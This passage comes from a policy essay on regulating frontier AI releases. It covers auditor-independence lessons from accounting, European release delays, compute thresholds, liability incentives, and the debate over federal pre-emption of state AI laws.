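- gives the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor to a committee of independent directors;
- requires the lead audit partner to change at least every five years;
- makes a company wait a year before its auditor can audit it again, if it has hired a member of the audit team as a top finance executive;
- created a public board that inspects audit firms and can punish them.

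Under the act, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, unlike in the Gujarat experiment. But the executives who prepared the accounts no longer make that choice, and someone else checks the auditor's work.

AI developers could adopt several of these rules now, because a ban on consulting or a waiting period for new jobs does not require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic has already barred reviewers with a financial interest in the company. It could also add a waiting period before hiring former reviewers and let the Trust choose reviewers instead of approving the company's choices.

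An inspector can check a financial auditor's work against detailed written standards. Someone inspecting an AI review could check whether the reviewer had read the attack transcripts for Model X, but would have no comparable standard for judging whether the reviewer drew the right conclusion from them.

Accounting also has many more qualified people, even though four firms audit most of the largest companies. A firm with hundreds of partners can easily meet a five-year limit. In AI, many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at a developer, own shares in one or are close to someone who works there. Each new conflict-of-interest rule would exclude some of them. If METR had to stop reviewing Anthropic after five years, its replacement might be more independent but less able to notice a bad test.

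## Whether outside rules can keep up, and what they cost

Critics of outside release conditions argue that laws based on today's test methods will be out of date by the time they apply, because developers will have changed how they build models. They also say the rules delay models that could help customers find a drug or repair insecure software. In their view, companies spend their effort on documents that lawyers can defend, then repeat much of that work for California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, which each have their own forms and deadlines. If the critics are right on all of these points, the rules burden the public and do little to improve safety.

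### Late and missing releases in Europe

Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to measure. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from June 2026, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7 percent reached the UK later or not at all, making 68 cases across the two markets. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 cases (82 percent). Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

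Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain's law is broadly similar to the EU's, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Unclear rules can therefore delay a product even when clear rules with the same content would not.

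GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or stopped any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. In the first five months of 2026, no public release came late to either market, although companies limited some models, such as Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. CSIS reports that on 12 June the US government blocked access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not American citizens. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than regulation.

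GovAI's summary gives the length of only one delay. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, reached the EU 71 days late. If a company releases a major model about every 110 days, a 71-day delay takes up nearly two thirds of the time before the next release. But European software developers could build on Claude 3 Opus from the first day, so the delay mainly affected people who wanted to use the chatbot.

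The researchers inferred the causes of the delays from public sources, and the study has not been formally peer reviewed. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late products, and they have an interest in doing so. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, asks policymakers only to consider delays when they design AI rules. GovAI did not try to compare what Europeans lost by waiting with what the rules protected.

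The findings also provide little evidence about approval before release, which no government in the study required. A review like the one for new drugs would delay every model it covered by at least the length of the review.

### Compute limits as a trigger

A law on dangerous models has to define which models it covers before anyone has tested them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and California and New York start at 10²⁶. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends such thresholds as a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a threshold picks out those that deserve closer scrutiny. A developer can also calculate training compute before training starts, without having to judge how dangerous the model will be.

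A fixed limit covers more models each year as developers build bigger ones. Using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, CSIS counted about 18 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in May 2026, three of them with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above the lower limit by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148). An office staffed to examine 18 models could not give 165 the same attention, and many of them would be far behind the frontier by then.

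Nobody outside the companies can count these models reliably. Epoch AI had projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but its count includes only models whose compute it can estimate, so secrecy may explain part of the gap. CSIS concluded from published estimates that California's law would cover only OpenAI and xAI, although Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

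Fixed limits on training compute can also miss dangerous models, because newer models get extra training in reasoning and spend more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had the extra training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a science test and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems, with little additional compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. That is a tenth of the EU's limit and a hundredth of California's.

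The EU has the legal tools to deal with both problems. The AI Office can designate a model below the limit, and the Commission can change the limit without a new law. The Commission has been slow to use this second power. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported in August 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans the next month. An internal note in February 2026 made the review a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, even though experts and EU governments had urged one.

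The limit could instead rise automatically with the largest training run. A law might, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest so far. If the largest run grew from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the limit would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶. Regulators would have a manageable number of models to examine, but a model that needed safeguards last year could fall outside the law without becoming any safer.

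An outdated compute limit does moderate damage if it determines only who has to test. Model X would still pass or fail based on the biology trial and the attacks on its safeguards. It would do much more damage if a law used the compute limit to decide which models a company could release.

### Rules that arrive late

The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It became law six days before the deadline and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) shows how unprepared the regulatory system was. The Commission published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk only in May or June, and the first harmonised standard followed in October, more than two months after the original deadline.

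Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that detailed rules take longer than legislators expect, but it is weaker evidence against release gates, because the EU did not postpone the duties for frontier models. The AI Act left the detail of those duties to the Code of Practice. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI code delayed until August* reported that the Code also missed its legal deadline. It still came out before the duties applied and within a year of the Act's entry into force, a year in which Anthropic revised its own policy three times.

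The US Congress has been slower. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. They later split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

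### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. It might commit to "appropriate testing" rather than 500 hours of expert attacks on Model X. OpenAI's binding framework is less specific than its voluntary one about safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. That fits this incentive but proves little, because it is a single case and OpenAI's motive is unknown.

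A good study would compare each company's framework before and after a law took effect, counting the promises that specify a test, a number, a deadline or a person. Companies the law doesn't cover could serve as a comparison group. Nobody appears to have published such a study of frontier developers.

Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for explicit references to the AI Act and found few. Most of those on models' description pages claimed compliance or made later users responsible for it, and some asserted that the Act did not apply. This looks like defensive writing, though the study did not single out frontier developers.

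The EU also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared five days after enforcement began. By then the requirement had led many more developers to publish summaries, but some were apparently poor; a headline in the news outlet Euractiv described the disclosures as "half-hearted".

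Liability can't be the main reason safety frameworks are vague, because they were vague before the state laws took effect. SaferAI's low scores for company frameworks date from 2025, when breaking a framework carried no specific penalty in California. The current penalty is also small. If a company had a 5 percent chance of breaking a promise to attack Model X for 500 hours, the expected fine would be at most $50,000. Bad publicity might worry a company more, but breaking a voluntary promise can cause that too.

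Legislators can reduce the incentive to write vaguely by penalising vagueness. California mostly punishes a company for departing from what it wrote, so writing less is safer for the company. New York, however, requires a description "in detail", and the EU's Code requires measurable tiers of capability. A company that replaced its figures with words like "appropriate" could breach requirements like these for that alone.

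### One national rule or many state rules

Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that differing state laws help established companies with large legal departments and shut out startups with little capital. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would come from additional tax revenue as AI adoption sped up, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

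Few of those bills concern the release of frontier models. The heavier duties in California and New York apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which excludes almost every startup. A large developer could write one framework for both states and meet the stricter reporting deadline. EU rules add work because they cover more risks and more kinds of incident. Duplicate rules add costs, but contradictory rules would be worse. The example of contradictory rules that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave at a debate in December concerned age checks rather than model releases (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

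OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from 2 June, proposes a federal law based on state ones, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the requirements shared by California, New York and Illinois, such as published frameworks and incident reports. It would add whistleblower protection, which New York's law lacks, and annual audits like those in Illinois. It would then override state laws on the same risks (pre-emption).

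The blueprint goes beyond the state laws by requiring the federal testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it has enough staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. For example, if the law allowed 30 days for Model X and CAISI's biologists were busy with a rival's model, the company could launch on day 31 with no official opinion on the biology trial.

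Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that under the plan Congress could override state laws at once, while test methods, definitions and qualified assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, the country might have no working state or federal law. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", for example, although several of its duties depend on the term. thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, is more favourable and thinks the exchange could be an acceptable minimum if the details are good.

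OpenAI has also suggested a way to get similar rules without Congress. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urges states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. But he wants states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, so under his proposal a state should not hire its own testers for Model X.

The broadest form of pre-emption has little support in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*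 (2026)).

Later proposals are narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, and Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn. They would treat state rules on frontier developers differently:

| Proposal | A stricter state rule | A weaker state rule |
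|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Survives unless it conflicts with the federal law | The same |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Suspended for three years if it governs how developers build models | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Blocked if it adds duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | The same |
| Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act, November | Survives | Gives way to the federal rule |

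Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection implies that if AI changes too fast for legislators, as critics argue, freezing state law is also risky.

Trahan's November version would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed. California could then add a limit on successful attacks, and companies would still face different rules in different states. Somebody would also have to decide which rules are stricter. That is hard when one rule requires a short incident report within 72 hours and another requires a full report within 15 days, because each protects the public in a different way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,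 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should help her version, but nobody on the December panel was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

### Fixing the outcome and leaving the method open

Legislators could avoid outdated test methods by writing only the required result into law. The FRONTIER Act does this by requiring companies to reduce catastrophic risk adequately and letting competing licensed organisations choose how to check that they have. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that it lets methods improve while the government can revoke the licence of an organisation whose work fails.

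This makes results somewhat less comparable, since two verifiers could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. It also depends on someone noticing when a verifier does bad work, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. If a careless verifier approved releases that carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years. So officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves instead of waiting for a catastrophe to expose bad work.

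An expert body could also update the requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that a panel meet regularly to revise compute limits. The same approach could work for test methods, such as how long experts should attack a model and how they should count successes. Companies would be somewhat less certain about next year's rules, and elected legislators would give up some control over them. Giving up that control is easier to defend for test methods than for the amount of risk the public has to accept. The Commission's hesitation over its compute limit shows that a power to update is not enough, so a law could set dates by which the body must either change a requirement or publish its reasons for keeping it.

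The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its transparency and audit duties, and its freeze on state laws, after three years unless Congress renewed them. That deadline would force a review, but a divided Congress could end the duties by failing to agree. States could then legislate again, though they would have lost three years of experience with their own rules.
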